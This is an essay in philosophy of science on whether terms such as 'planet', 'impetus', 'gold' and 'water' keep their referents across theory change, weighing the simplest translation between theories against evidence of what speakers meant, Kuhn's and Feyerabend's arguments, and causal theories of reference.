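# Whether scientific terms keep their referents when theories change, and whether the simplest translation finds them

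## What it means for a scientific term to keep its referent

Scientists often keep a word after giving up the theory that went with it. Astronomers wrote of "the earth" before and after Copernicus, and physicists wrote of "mass" before and after Einstein. Other words disappear with their theory, such as "phlogiston," the name for a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. In both cases, philosophers of science ask what the old word named and whether anything in the new theory corresponds to it. Reference is the relation between a word and what it names, and the referent is the thing, kind or quantity named. The debate took its modern form in 1962, when the historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend each argued that a change of theory can change what scientific words are about.

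An obvious first step for a historian who wants to know what an old word named is to translate the old theory into the new one in the simplest way that works. The simplest translation may still be wrong about what earlier speakers meant, because that depends on facts about the speakers rather than on how simple the translation is.

### Meaning and referent

Sankey (2000), in *The language of science*, separates meaning from referent with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. "The Evening Star" and "the Morning Star" both name Venus. A person can understand both expressions without knowing that they name the same planet, because the first is associated with the description of a bright body in the west after sunset and the second with the description of a bright body in the east before dawn. The description is the meaning, which Frege called the sense, and Venus is the referent.

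Suppose one person says that the Evening Star is a star, and another says that the Morning Star is a planet. They cannot both be right, since they are talking about the same body and no planet is a star. They disagree even though the names they use differ in meaning. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used this point against Kuhn and Feyerabend in 1967, arguing that rival theories can contradict each other as long as their terms share referents, even if the terms' meanings have changed.

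Without a shared referent, the two speakers would not disagree. If the Morning Star had been Jupiter, the second speaker would still have said something true, but it would have had no bearing on the first speaker's mistake. Similarly, if the terms of a new theory name none of the things the old terms named, then, as Sankey explains, the old theory makes no prediction that the new one contradicts, and no experiment can decide between them. Nor can later scientists claim to know more than earlier ones about the same objects, because they are talking about different objects. Philosophers who believe in scientific progress therefore care a great deal about reference, but they do not need every term to keep its referent. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, points out that a comparison can begin even if only some of the terms do.

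McDowell (2025) reads Kuhn as rejecting the idea that the meaning of a scientific term is the sum of its sense and its extension (the things it applies to). If that reading is right, Frege's example makes an assumption Kuhn would not have granted. But we can still ask whether two groups of speakers applied a word to the same things, which is all the argument about disagreement requires.

### Mappings between theories

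A mapping, stated as a list of rules, assigns each term of an old theory one thing, several things, or nothing in the new theory.

A criminal case shows the forms that a mapping can take. Raatikainen recalls the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that "Jack the Ripper" may simply name whoever committed all or most of a certain set of murders. Suppose a later detective works out what happened and has to match the name in the old files to the people in the new account. If one man did the killings, the mapping is one to one. If two men did half of them each, the detective might match the name to both, which makes the mapping one to many. If the first man killed only in the spring and the second only in the autumn, each report in the files plainly concerns one of them, so the mapping depends on context, with one rule for spring reports and another for autumn ones. These variations are invented,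 but Raatikainen himself supplies the last case, in which every murder had a different culprit or all the deaths were improbable accidents. Then there was no Jack the Ripper, and the name maps to nothing.

Each form has defenders for some scientific term. Most philosophers map "phlogiston" to nothing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) summarizes the philosopher Hartry Field's proposal that "mass", as Newton's followers used it, referred in part to each of two quantities in relativity theory. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn makes dependence on context part of what a translation manual is. In his account, the manual lists which string of words may replace which, "as a function of context", without turning a truth into a falsehood.

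Kuhn thought that no such manual exists for some old theories. He had already argued in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982) that a historian can interpret an old theory in modern language but cannot translate it, and he complained that his critics required a translation only to preserve reference. A mapping is narrower than a translation because it records what the old words named but not their associations. An old text may therefore allow a mapping even if it cannot be translated in Kuhn's sense.

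### Economy and the price of error

Most old theories allow more than one mapping, so there must be a way to rank them. One mapping is more economical than another if it takes less writing to state its rules and list its exceptions, which are the old accepted statements it makes false. For example, if "the Evening Star" is mapped to Venus, the old belief that the Evening Star shines in the west after sunset comes out true, but the old belief that it is a star comes out false and is listed as an exception.

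The idea is closely related to the minimum description length principle in computer science, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain it as a problem of sending messages. Two people have the same table describing the weather on fourteen Saturday mornings, but only the sender's copy has the last column, which marks each morning as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. The sender could transmit the column entry by entry, which takes 14 bits, or transmit a rule that predicts the entries from the weather and then list the mornings that the rule gets wrong. The best rule is the one for which the rule and its exceptions together take the fewest bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes the quantity to minimize as L(H) + L(D|H),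 the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data when encoded with the help of the hypothesis. For an old theory, the mapping is the hypothesis and the statements that earlier scientists accepted are the data.

Suppose a historian has two mappings for the same old theory. Mapping A needs one rule and leaves six accepted statements false, while Mapping B needs three rules and leaves one false. Each rule adds 10 units to the sum.

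| | Rules | Exceptions | Total at 5 units an exception | Total at 3 units an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping A | 1 | 6 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 + 18 = 28 |
| Mapping B | 3 | 1 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 30 + 3 = 33 |

Mapping B is the simplest when each exception adds 5 units, and mapping A is the simplest when each adds 3. At 4 units they have the same total, since 10 + 6 × 4 and 30 + 4 both equal 34. The old and new theories are the same in both columns of totals, so which mapping is simplest depends on the penalty per exception, which someone has to set.

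Quinlan and Rivest find the same dependence in their own method, where two adjustable weights express a bias against large rules or against many exceptions. Pushed to the limit, the first bias yields a single crude rule that puts every object in the most common class, and the second yields a rule with no exceptions, however elaborate. Mappings for an old theory have similar extremes. If errors carry almost no penalty, the mapping that scores best may be "none of these words named anything", and if the penalty is very large, the best mapping includes a special rule for every awkward passage. Quinlan and Rivest can judge a rule by how well it sorts new objects. A historian has no test as clean, although checking the mapping against a letter that nobody consulted in drawing it up comes close.

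The length of a rule also depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another, so the procedure risks becoming arbitrary. A historian could coin a new word, stipulate that it names whatever makes the old theory come out true, and claim a mapping with one rule and no exceptions. Scorzato (2012), in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, addresses the general argument that any theory becomes trivially simple in a language made to suit it. He replies that the concepts that would make a theory so short are not, in general, measurable, and that a fair count must include the definitions of measurable concepts in terms of them. By the same standard, the historian must count the definition of the coined word in the vocabulary of the new theory. Scorzato concedes that his requirement blocks the trick only when a theory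 has rich consequences, not in toy examples, so it may not help with a mapping of one or two isolated terms.

How much this matters in practice depends on how many candidate referents lie close together. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, compares it to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams, a bag of them weighing 49 or 52 grams holds ten coins, because a bag can't hold 9.8 coins. Small errors are harmless when the possible answers are far apart, but when they are close together, as mathematical functions are, the slightest change in a description picks out a different one. So when a term in an old theory has only one plausible referent, that candidate is likely to win almost regardless of how heavily errors are penalized. The penalty can decide the result when there are several close candidates.

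### Comparing the simplest mapping with what speakers meant

The test for each historical case has two steps. The first is to find the most economical mapping and state the penalty for error at which it is the most economical. The second is to compare that mapping with speaker evidence, which is evidence of what users of a term meant that does not depend on the mapping under test. The second step is necessary because the first favours charity, the policy of interpreting speakers so that what they said comes out true or at least reasonable, and speakers are sometimes badly wrong.

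Speaker evidence consists of the samples to which people applied the word, the tests they used to decide whether it applied, the inferences they drew with it, and the corrections they accepted or refused. Kuhn's account of how students learn the Newtonian term "force" contains the first three. Teachers show students samples, such as a stretched spring, and contrasting cases in which no force acts, such as a block of ice sliding across a sheet of glass, which Kuhn remembered from a lecture. Students learn a test, which is to measure forces with a spring balance. They also learn to infer from a stone's fall that a force is at work. No Aristotelian would have drawn that inference, because Aristotelians regarded a falling stone as a standard case of motion without force.

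The classic example of using a speaker's corrections as evidence for a translation is a case imagined by the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out in detail. A linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language who says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist tries the word as a question, gets a yes when another rabbit appears and a no when an owl does, and so builds up a translation. Dead scientists can't answer such questions, so the nearest substitute is a dispute in which a contemporary proposed a new use for a word and others adopted it or objected. *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* (2005) uses the biological term "homology" to argue that researchers' aims in using a term also matter. Those aims tend to show in which inferences people bothered to draw.

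Kuhn also describes a case in which, if he is right, the simplest translation gives the wrong referent. A modern reader will take "the energy element *hν*" in Max Planck's early papers on radiation to mean the quantum, an indivisible packet of energy. This translation needs only one rule, since the formula is the same. But Kuhn found passages that made little sense on that reading, and they began to become clear when he supposed that Planck, before 1907, was only mentally dividing a continuous range of energies, any of which a physical system could have.

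The same case shows how the reasoning can become circular. The passages that suggest Planck's phrase did not refer to the quantum would also be listed as exceptions to that mapping. Someone who counts them both as exceptions and as evidence about the speaker has compared the mapping with itself. Independent support would have to come from elsewhere, such as how Planck carried out a calculation or answered a colleague. A cruder version of the mistake is to describe the evidence in the new theory's terms, as when a historian reports that Planck "applied the phrase to quanta".

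Complete independence is probably impossible. The spring balance measures force only for someone who accepts Hooke's law, which says that a spring's pull is proportional to its stretch. Kuhn holds that in learning such laws, students learn the word "force" and the facts together. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, notes that Quine's arguments seem to leave no line between the assumptions that define a term and those that merely use it. A historian can still choose the evidence before writing the mapping, describe the samples in words that both sides would have accepted, and avoid counting any sentence twice.

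Even good evidence may not single out one translation. In Quine's example, speakers' answers that support translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" support "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine concluded that no fact settles what the word refers to. A more cautious conclusion is that evidence from speakers can rule out a translation more easily than it can establish one.

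### Five views of what fixes a referent

Kuhn and Feyerabend hold that a term's reference depends on its theory, so after a deep enough change of theory the old word names something else or nothing. Supporters of the causal theory of reference answer that a term names whatever kind of thing its users were in contact with when they introduced it, even if they described it wrongly. Others take the referent to be whatever best fills the role that the old theory gave the term, even if nothing fills it perfectly. Field holds that a word can partly name two or more things without determinately naming any of them. Some philosophers hold that past use leaves certain cases undecided, and that later speakers settle them by a decision that the facts do not determine.

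## The view that reference changes with the theory

Feyerabend and Kuhn reached similar conclusions in 1962 while working on different problems. Feyerabend was attacking a popular account of how new physical theories explain old ones. Kuhn was trying to understand passages in old scientific texts that looked like nonsense, and he came to think that readers were giving the words modern meanings. Feyerabend's argument is easier to state than Kuhn's, which Kuhn was still revising almost thirty years later.

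### Feyerabend's argument from inconsistent principles

The account that Feyerabend attacked came from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. According to Nagel, physicists reduce an old theory to a new one by deducing the old laws from the new theory, and the words in the old laws keep their meanings throughout. Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, argues that this usually fails when both theories are very general. His argument has four steps:

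1. The principles of the old theory help to fix the meanings of its terms.
2. Some of those principles contradict the new and better theory.
3. Anyone who accepts the new theory must therefore drop those principles and put new ones in their place.
4. The old meanings go with the old principles, so the old terms either disappear or acquire new meanings.

His main example is a theory of thrown objects. Aristotelians held that every motion needs a cause for as long as it lasts, which makes it hard to explain why a stone keeps moving after it leaves the hand. Supporters of the impetus theory answered that the hand gives the stone an inner force, the impetus, which air resistance and the stone's weight gradually use up. In empty space, with no outside force acting, the impetus would stay constant and the stone would move at a constant speed, as Newton's theory also predicts.

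Feyerabend concludes that nobody can reasonably define impetus in Newton's terms. The obvious candidate is momentum, which is mass multiplied by velocity, the same measure proposed for impetus. But impetus was supposed to push the stone along, whereas momentum is a result of the stone's motion. A force acting on the stone would have the right causal role, but by Newton's second law the force on a body moving at constant velocity is zero. Adding a resisting medium would make the force positive, but then the stone would no longer be in empty space.

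Translating "impetus" as "momentum" is very economical, since it takes one rule and keeps both the measure of impetus and the law that impetus stays constant in empty space. The evidence from how people used the word is divided. Feyerabend describes a crude test for impetus, stopping the moving body in soft wax and looking at the effect, and momentum fits that test fairly well. But people needed the word because they thought a moving stone required a mover, and momentum does not supply one. The second consideration seems weightier, since without the supposed need for a mover there would have been no reason to talk about impetus at all. If so, the simplest translation is wrong and "impetus" named nothing.

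Step 2 of the argument has a weakness, because "Every motion needs a mover" contradicts Newton only if both sides mean much the same by "motion" and "mover". Feyerabend anticipated a version of this objection, in which a critic says that "force" has different meanings in the two theories and so the calculation that gives zero is invalid. He replied that he could use the word "cause" instead, and that a critic who then objected to "cause" would be proving his point. This reply defends a claim about meaning well, but it supports a claim about reference much less. The two theories conflict only if they concern the same moving stones, so some of their terms must share referents.

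Feyerabend's claim was about what exists as well as about meaning, since he wrote that a new general theory replaces all the entities of the old one. He applied the argument to temperature and mass too, although physicists kept those words. Norton quotes a 1965 paper in which Feyerabend adds that meaning changes when a new theory alters the system of classes into which people sort things. Kuhn's later argument starts from the same idea.

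### Kuhn's argument from kinds

McDonough (2003) describes how Kuhn, in the last fifteen years of his career, increasingly located incommensurability in kind terms, which are words for sorts of things. Most of them can take an indefinite article, as in "a dog" or "a planet".

First, people learn kind terms in groups. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn points out that students of Newtonian mechanics learn "mass" and "weight" together with the laws that contain them. Some students take the second law for granted and treat the law of gravity as a discovery, while others do the reverse. Because the terms are connected, a change to one affects the others. For example, when Newtonians decided that circular motion requires a force, they also had to decide that motion in a straight line at constant speed does not.

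The second premise is the no-overlap principle. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) states that no two kind terms may share referents unless one kind contains the other. The terms "dog" and "mammal" can share referents because every dog is a mammal, but "dog" and "cat" cannot. If people found an animal that was both a dog and a cat, they could not simply apply both words to it and would have to redraw part of their classification. Kuhn's more realistic example is the platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young.

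The two premises imply that the word "planet" changed its reference when Copernicus's theory replaced that of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the centre. Ptolemy's followers took planets to be the bodies that wander against the background of the fixed stars, while Copernicus's followers took them to be the bodies that travel around the Sun.

| Body | A planet for Ptolemy's followers? | A planet for Copernicus's followers? |
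|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Yes | Yes |
| Sun | Yes | No |
| Moon | Yes | No |
| Earth | No | Yes |

The two classes share five members, but neither contains the other. A Ptolemaic astronomer therefore can't add the Copernican kind to his vocabulary and keep his own, because Mars would then belong to two overlapping kinds. This matters to Kuhn because kind terms support induction. An astronomer who used both words at once would not know whether to extend what he learned about Mars to the Moon or to the Earth. A historian can learn both vocabularies, but Kuhn says this makes her bilingual, not a translator, and she always has to remember which community is speaking.

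The no-overlap principle seems too strong as a general rule. Acids and organic compounds overlap, and neither class contains the other, yet chemists use both terms without confusion. Kuhn would do better to apply the principle only to rival classifications with the same purpose. The objection does not undermine the "planet" example, because the two uses of the word are rival ways of classifying the same bodies to explain their movements.

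The shortest mapping also misleads for "planet". Keeping the word and its modern referents takes a very short rule, but it leaves at least three accepted statements false: that the Sun is a planet, that the Moon is one, and that the earth is not. A longer rule maps the old word to "bright body that moves regularly against the fixed stars" and makes all three true. Both mappings leave the belief that planets travel around the earth as an exception. If each exception adds 5 units, the longer rule gives the simpler translation overall as long as its extra words add less than 15.

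Astronomers tested whether a body was a planet by watching whether it changed position among the stars, which supports the longer rule. McDowell reads Kuhn as holding that we understand an old vocabulary by recognizing the problems it was developed to solve. On that reading too, the Sun and Moon belong in the old class, because their motions posed the same problem as the motion of Mars. A historian who notices only that the word has survived can easily miss the change. *Redefining Revolutions* (Aberdein 2018) gives a political parallel in Augustus, who reused much of the Roman Republic's terminology after he had replaced the Republic.

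Kuhn's claim about "earth" is harder to accept. He wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that part of what Copernicus's opponents meant by "earth" was fixed position, so that the idea of a moving earth really was mad until the word changed its meaning. That may describe how the idea sounded to them, but both sides used the word for the ground under their feet and would have agreed about every sample of it. If fixed position had been essential to the word's reference, "the earth" would have named nothing before Copernicus, and his opponents would not have been wrong when they denied that it moved.

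### Translation and comparison

Kuhn illustrates the failure of translation with the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". French speakers classify floor coverings differently, using words such as *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*. For any particular cat on any particular mat, some French sentence describes the same situation, but no single French sentence covers all and only the situations that the English one does. The English sentence can therefore be matched to a French one in each context, even if it can't be translated in Kuhn's sense, and an English speaker and a French speaker can still disagree about where the cat sat.

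Scheffler's reply, that shared reference is enough for comparison, relies on the same possibility. In astronomy, the names of individual bodies provide the shared referents. Ptolemy's followers held that Venus travels around the earth, and Copernicus's followers denied it. They contradicted each other as long as "Venus" and "the earth" kept their referents, even if "planet" had changed its referents. Observers could also test Ptolemy's arrangement, in which Venus never passes behind the Sun and so never looks almost fully lit from the earth. Galileo saw through his telescope that it sometimes does.

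In *Translation Failure Between Theories*, Sankey accepts this answer about comparison but argues that Kuhn and Feyerabend were right about translation. Two terms can have the same referent without being translations of each other, because a translation must also preserve the way the referent is determined. On Sankey's criterion, a term cannot be translated into a theory's language if no expression in that language can have its reference determined in the same set of ways. This happens when the new theory rules out a description that speakers of the old theory relied on. It also happens when those speakers picked out a referent in two ways that, according to the new theory, pick out different things.

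The old use of "planet" meets the criterion. Astronomers picked out planets both by pointing to samples such as Mars and by describing them as bodies that travel around the earth. A Copernican denies that the description fits Mars, so he can't have a term whose reference is determined in both ways. Sankey limits the failure of translation to a theory's special vocabulary, so the Copernican can still explain in ordinary words how Ptolemy's followers used "planet".

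By 1990 Kuhn agreed with much of this. He said that incommensurability, properly understood, did not threaten the rational evaluation of theories. He also said that two vocabularies must overlap in major ways, or nobody could learn the second one or judge a theory that required it. He still denied that either vocabulary could be true or false as a whole, although he thought one might suit some purposes better.

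The wider claim that scientific revolutions generally involve incompatible vocabularies has weaker support. Aberdein describes the philosopher Moti Mizrahi's objection that a change of reference does not entail that the concepts of two theories are incompatible. Mizrahi also cites an episode from the history of medicine in which concepts survived a revolution. He offers it only as a reason to doubt a generalization from a few selected cases, not as a refutation. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* accepts that such terms can change reference but finds that the defenders of Kuhn's thesis have not conclusively established it. The case of "planet" is good evidence that reference sometimes changes with a theory, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

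### How close together the possible referents lie

Norton explains the disagreement with the point he illustrates with the bag of coins, that errors do less harm when the possible answers are far apart. He calls a space of possible referents dense if a small change of theory can shift a term from one referent to another, and sparse if the term would keep its referent. Jews, Christians and Muslims base their descriptions of Jerusalem on contradictory beliefs, but they all refer to the same city because no other city nearby fits most of what they say. The point does not depend on a particular theory of reference. Even if descriptions determine what a word names, a partly false description can still pick out the right thing when nothing else fits nearly as well.

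In a sparse space, the most economical mapping is far more economical than its rivals. Take six things that Copernicus's opponents believed about the earth: people walk on it, crops grow on it, seas cover part of it, its shadow darkens the Moon during an eclipse, it is at rest, and it lies at the centre of the universe. Mapping "the earth" to the body under our feet makes only the last two false. The nearest rival in Copernicus's system is the Sun, which he placed at rest near the centre. Mapping "the earth" to the Sun makes those two beliefs true or nearly true, but it makes the other four false.

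If a rule counts as 10 units and an exception as 5, the first mapping totals 20 units and the second 30. The first is better whatever penalty above zero the historian chooses, and its lead grows with every further belief about fields, mines or harbours. Here the simplest mapping agrees with the speaker evidence.

The candidate referents for "planet" are much closer to one another. Norton allows sets to count as referents, and the eight bodies in the table can form 255 different classes, many of which differ by a single member. Someone who thinks that only a few of these classes are genuine kinds will have fewer candidates to consider, but at least two remain plausible. A modest change in the penalty for a longer rule can then change which mapping is simplest.

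Norton goes further and claims that people's views about reference follow from their prior views about realism. Realists, who think successive theories come closer to the truth, will find the space sparse and reference stable. Antirealists, who think theories partly construct the things they describe, will find it dense, because in their view any adjustment to a theory creates a slightly different object. If Norton is right, the dispute can't be settled until the two sides agree about realism, and he does not expect them to.

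Kuhn's case offers good evidence for this. Norton quotes him as denying that we can make sense of what is "really there" independently of a theory, which would explain his odd claim about "earth". In a 1990 lecture, Kuhn described his position as "a sort of post-Darwinian Kantianism". He meant that a community's vocabulary makes its experience possible, as Kant thought fixed categories did, but that vocabularies change. He rejected the idea, in the same lecture, that people invent or construct the world.

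Antirealism alone does not explain which terms Kuhn thought had changed their referents, because a general doubt about what really exists would apply equally to every term. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he accepts that "gold" has referred to almost the same samples throughout history, but insists that "planet" and "star" have not.

Feyerabend fits the diagnosis less well. Norton cites a passage in which Feyerabend treats the distance between two events as constituted by the principles of a theory, which does sound antirealist. But Feyerabend also rejects instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for prediction and make no statements about the world. He admits that instrumentalism would make his argument inapplicable, since tools can't contradict each other. But he objects that nobody has explained why a new theory should count as a mere tool when the older and less adequate principles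 do not. Treating all of them as tools would mean reducing knowledge to sense-data, which he thought he had shown to be impossible. His argument works only if theories make claims that can conflict, so it is incompatible with at least one well-known kind of antirealism.

Realists can accept that some terms change their referents. A realist who believes that the Sun, the Moon and the earth exist independently of any theory can still agree that astronomers moved all three into or out of the class of planets. Norton's example of an imaginary state called Freedonia shows that density need not come from antirealism. If its founders are dividing up land with no natural boundaries, a slight shift in a line on the map may give the name "Freedonia" to a different territory, even though the land is real.

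## The view that samples and causes fix reference

Even Kuhn made an exception for "gold", whose reference has barely changed although people's beliefs about gold have changed a great deal. Around 1970, Kripke and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used cases like this to develop the causal theory of reference. According to this theory, people can use a new theory of metals to correct their old beliefs about gold without changing what the word names.

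### How a sample fixes a referent

First, someone singles out a sample, for instance by pointing to a nugget. The sample may also consist of events. Azzouni mentions instances of a particular set of symptoms, where the word usually names whatever causes them.

The speaker then applies the word to everything that has the same underlying nature as the sample. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) describes natural kinds as classes whose usual characteristics are "held together" by deep-lying mechanisms. The speaker need not know the mechanism. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains much of how gold behaves, but people named gold long before anyone knew about protons.

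Finally, other people learn the word in conversation and inherit its reference. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories* gives the example of Einstein. We can refer to him despite our false beliefs about him, because a chain of conversations connects our use of his name to the people who first gave it to him. We don't have to remember who taught us the name.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke uses gold to show how wrong people can be about a substance and still refer to it. He imagines that an optical illusion in the air around gold mines makes gold look yellow when it is really blue. If the illusion came to light, newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that it does not exist. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks like gold to an untrained eye but is a different substance. Kripke holds that people excluded it by learning more about gold and finding that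 pyrites lacked the properties they had discovered, not by changing the meaning of "gold". Fitting the popular description is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being gold.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rain has a long chemical formula, abbreviated as XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell the two liquids apart, and English speakers on Twin Earth call theirs "water".

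In 1750 nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. Putnam supposes that a typical speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth had the same beliefs, feelings and thoughts about what they called "water". Yet the speaker on Earth was talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ. If that is right, what is in a speaker's mind is not enough to determine what the word names.

Putnam holds that "water" already named only H₂O in 1750, even though an English speaker of the time would have called XYZ "water" too. He argues that to be water is to be the same liquid as the samples, and that finding out whether two liquids are the same may take a great deal of research. The speaker of 1750 would therefore have been making a mistake about XYZ, one that his successors could correct. Putnam also allows for bad samples. If someone points to a glass of gin and says "this liquid is called water", the definition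 fails, because it presupposes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people have called "water".

Putnam adds that most speakers rely on experts. He can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still names elms because other people can tell the difference. Most people who wear gold rings likewise rely on experts to identify gold. An assayer's records therefore give a historian better evidence of what "gold" referred to than the beliefs of people who only wore the metal.

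### Following the samples

The causal theory implies a simple way to map an old term. The historian finds out which samples people applied the term to, uses the new theory to identify the samples' underlying nature, and maps the term to whatever shares that nature. The old theory matters only if it helps to locate the samples.

Twin Earth shows why simplicity cannot be what makes a mapping correct. Suppose a historian receives two bundles of papers from 1750, one from each planet, that match word for word. General statements about how water looks and tastes are true of both liquids. Since the formula for H₂O is shorter, the simplest mapping for either bundle takes "water" to refer to H₂O, which is wrong for the Twin Earth bundle.

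A defender of economy could point out that the papers also contain sentences such as "the lake by our village is full of water". If that sentence was written on Twin Earth, it is false when "water" names H₂O, and enough sentences like it would make XYZ the simpler choice. But the historian can count them as exceptions only after finding out which lake the writer was talking about, and according to the causal theory, the writer's contact with that lake is what matters to the reference of "water".

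A translation's simplicity can still be evidence of reference. People who handle a substance every day usually get many things right about it, so the correct mapping should leave few exceptions, but this is only a tendency. Suppose a mining town's records list twenty nuggets as "gold", and three of them were pyrite. Mapping the word to gold alone takes one rule and leaves three false statements as exceptions. If each rule adds 10 units and each exception adds 5, this mapping totals 25 units, while mapping the word to both gold and pyrite takes two rules, leaves no exceptions and totals 20. If each exception adds only 3 units, the first mapping totals 19 and becomes the simpler one.

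The town's jewellers meant the same thing by "gold" in both calculations. If they sent back the three nuggets after an assayer tested them, they had never intended the word to cover pyrites. If they kept using the word for both gold and pyrites, the case that it referred only to gold would be much weaker.

### One sample belongs to many kinds

A gold nugget is also a piece of metal, so a causal theorist has to explain why pointing to it names gold and not metal in general. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because it concerns whether the speaker names the sample as gold or as metal.

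The British philosopher Peter Geach raised an early version of this problem in 1957. He argued that because pointing is ambiguous, someone who names a thing by pointing must also have in mind what sort of thing it is, as in "that man". Kripke replied in a note to *Naming and Necessity* that the speaker may have the wrong sort in mind. Someone could name the Evening Star thinking it was a star, when it is a planet.

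Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny made the problem widely known in a textbook. *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen 2024) quotes their example, the echidna, which is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate. They conclude that a speaker who introduces a word must apply some general category, such as "animal". As Raatikainen stresses, this is a limited concession to the older view that descriptions determine reference. "Animal" does not identify echidnas, and people who borrow the word later need not know the category. The category rules out the creature's colour as the referent but leaves both echidnas and mammals as candidates, so it does not fully solve the problem.

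Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher offered a more exact answer in 2000. Schloeder quotes their definition in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*. Speakers have a range of samples and a range of foils, which they contrast with the samples. They also have a list of properties that every sample has but no foil has in full. The term names whatever has the inner constitution that helps cause each of those properties in every sample and is absent from all the foils. If there is no such constitution, the term names nothing.

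For gold, the listed properties might include being soft and ductile (easily drawn into wire), both of which atomic number 79 helps to cause. Being a metal also helps to explain why gold is ductile, but if speakers used silver as a foil, "gold" cannot name metals in general, because silver is a metal too. This version gives historians specific evidence to look for, since old manuals and court cases often record what people refused to call gold.

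Reinikainen objects to theories that require a true description for every successful naming. If people can name cats only by thinking of them as a species of animal, they must already have a word for animal species, which would have needed an earlier description, and so on. Children also learn "dog" before they learn "animal". He therefore defends a purely causal account for some words, though not for highly theoretical ones such as "electron".

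The philosopher Max Deutsch recently argued that there is no qua problem to solve. *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* (Papic, 2024) sets out his argument. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, it does so because it is hot, not because it is acidic. Similarly, if Adam sees a strange creature and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", he speaks because the creature is an elephant, not because it is loud, so the word names elephants.

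Papic replies that a cause usually has many relevant properties. On the test she thinks Deutsch would accept, a property is relevant if the effect would not have happened without it. Both the heat of the acid and the thickness of the glass pass. That is harmless when we explain a breakage, because nobody expects a single relevant property, but a word must have a single referent. Being a mammal also seems to pass, since a creature that wasn't a mammal would not have been an elephant. Papic also counts the speaker's intentions among the relevant causes, which is awkward for a theory meant to do without them. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, concludes more generally that the causal theory seems to depend on unexplained intentionality, meaning the capacity of thoughts to be about things.

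Reinikainen's own, more selective solution is to look for a property that explains the vast majority of what the speaker can readily perceive in the sample. Being a cat explains why the creature has whiskers and hunts, but having whiskers does not explain why it is a cat. Being a mammal explains only some of its features, so "cat" names cats rather than mammals. To name animals in general, a speaker would need to see several species and call them all "animals".

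Reinikainen's rule deals better with kinds that are too broad than with kinds that are too narrow. Suppose the first sample of "tiger" was a Siberian tiger. Being a Siberian tiger explains everything about it that being a tiger explains, and also its thick coat, so the rule gives no reason to choose the wider kind. Devitt's idea that people attach a word to its referent repeatedly, through many samples, would help. Once speakers have also applied "tiger" to animals from India, it can't name only the Siberian ones. Stanford and Kitcher's foils keep the referent from being too broad. Most real words have a history that includes both varied samples and foils, so the qua problem is much less serious for them than for a word introduced by a single act of pointing.

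Sören Häggqvist and Åsa Wikforss argue that the view that samples and causes fix reference depends on treating microscopic structure as the essence of every natural kind, a doctrine that philosophers of science widely reject. Raatikainen (2021), in *Natural kind terms again*, replies that the theory's prospects are not that bleak. At least in Reinikainen's version, cats form a kind partly because of their ancestry, which is not a microscopic structure.

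### Whether reference becomes too easy

Scientists can't point to a sample of something they can't observe, so they often introduce a word for it through its effects. Critics of the causal theory object that such a word could hardly fail to refer. If "phlogiston" meant "whatever causes combustion", it would name oxygen, and chemists would have been wrong to conclude that phlogiston does not exist. Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that this would also trouble scientific realists, because if terms refer no matter how bad the theory is, a theory's success doesn't support the claim that its terms refer.

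Raatikainen thinks the critics have misread the theory. He quotes the philosopher Alexander Bird, who wrote that the theory was supposed to identify a term's referent with what causes us to use the term. According to Raatikainen, the causal chain in Kripke's theory links earlier speakers to later ones, not the referent to the speakers. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by description alone, even for a number, which causes nothing. If nothing fits the description, the name refers to nothing from the start. Raatikainen suggests that "phlogiston" meant roughly "the substance emitted in combustion". Oxygen does not fit that description, because burning bodies take it in.

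In 2007, Raatikainen also claimed that no leading supporter had ever held a purely causal theory. Deutsch and Reinikainen have since defended one for some terms, but Reinikainen agrees that a false description left "phlogiston" without a referent.

This answers the objection, but it narrows the theory. For terms like "phlogiston", reference again depends on what people believed, so a historian can't map them by following samples. The exact description matters too, since "whatever causes combustion" picks out oxygen, while "the substance emitted in combustion" picks out nothing. Even words for observable kinds may not all get their reference in the same way. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) examined how people use a biological term rather than their intuitions about what it refers to. It found both descriptive and causal-historical elements, and therefore rejected the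 assumption that one theory fits all natural kind terms.

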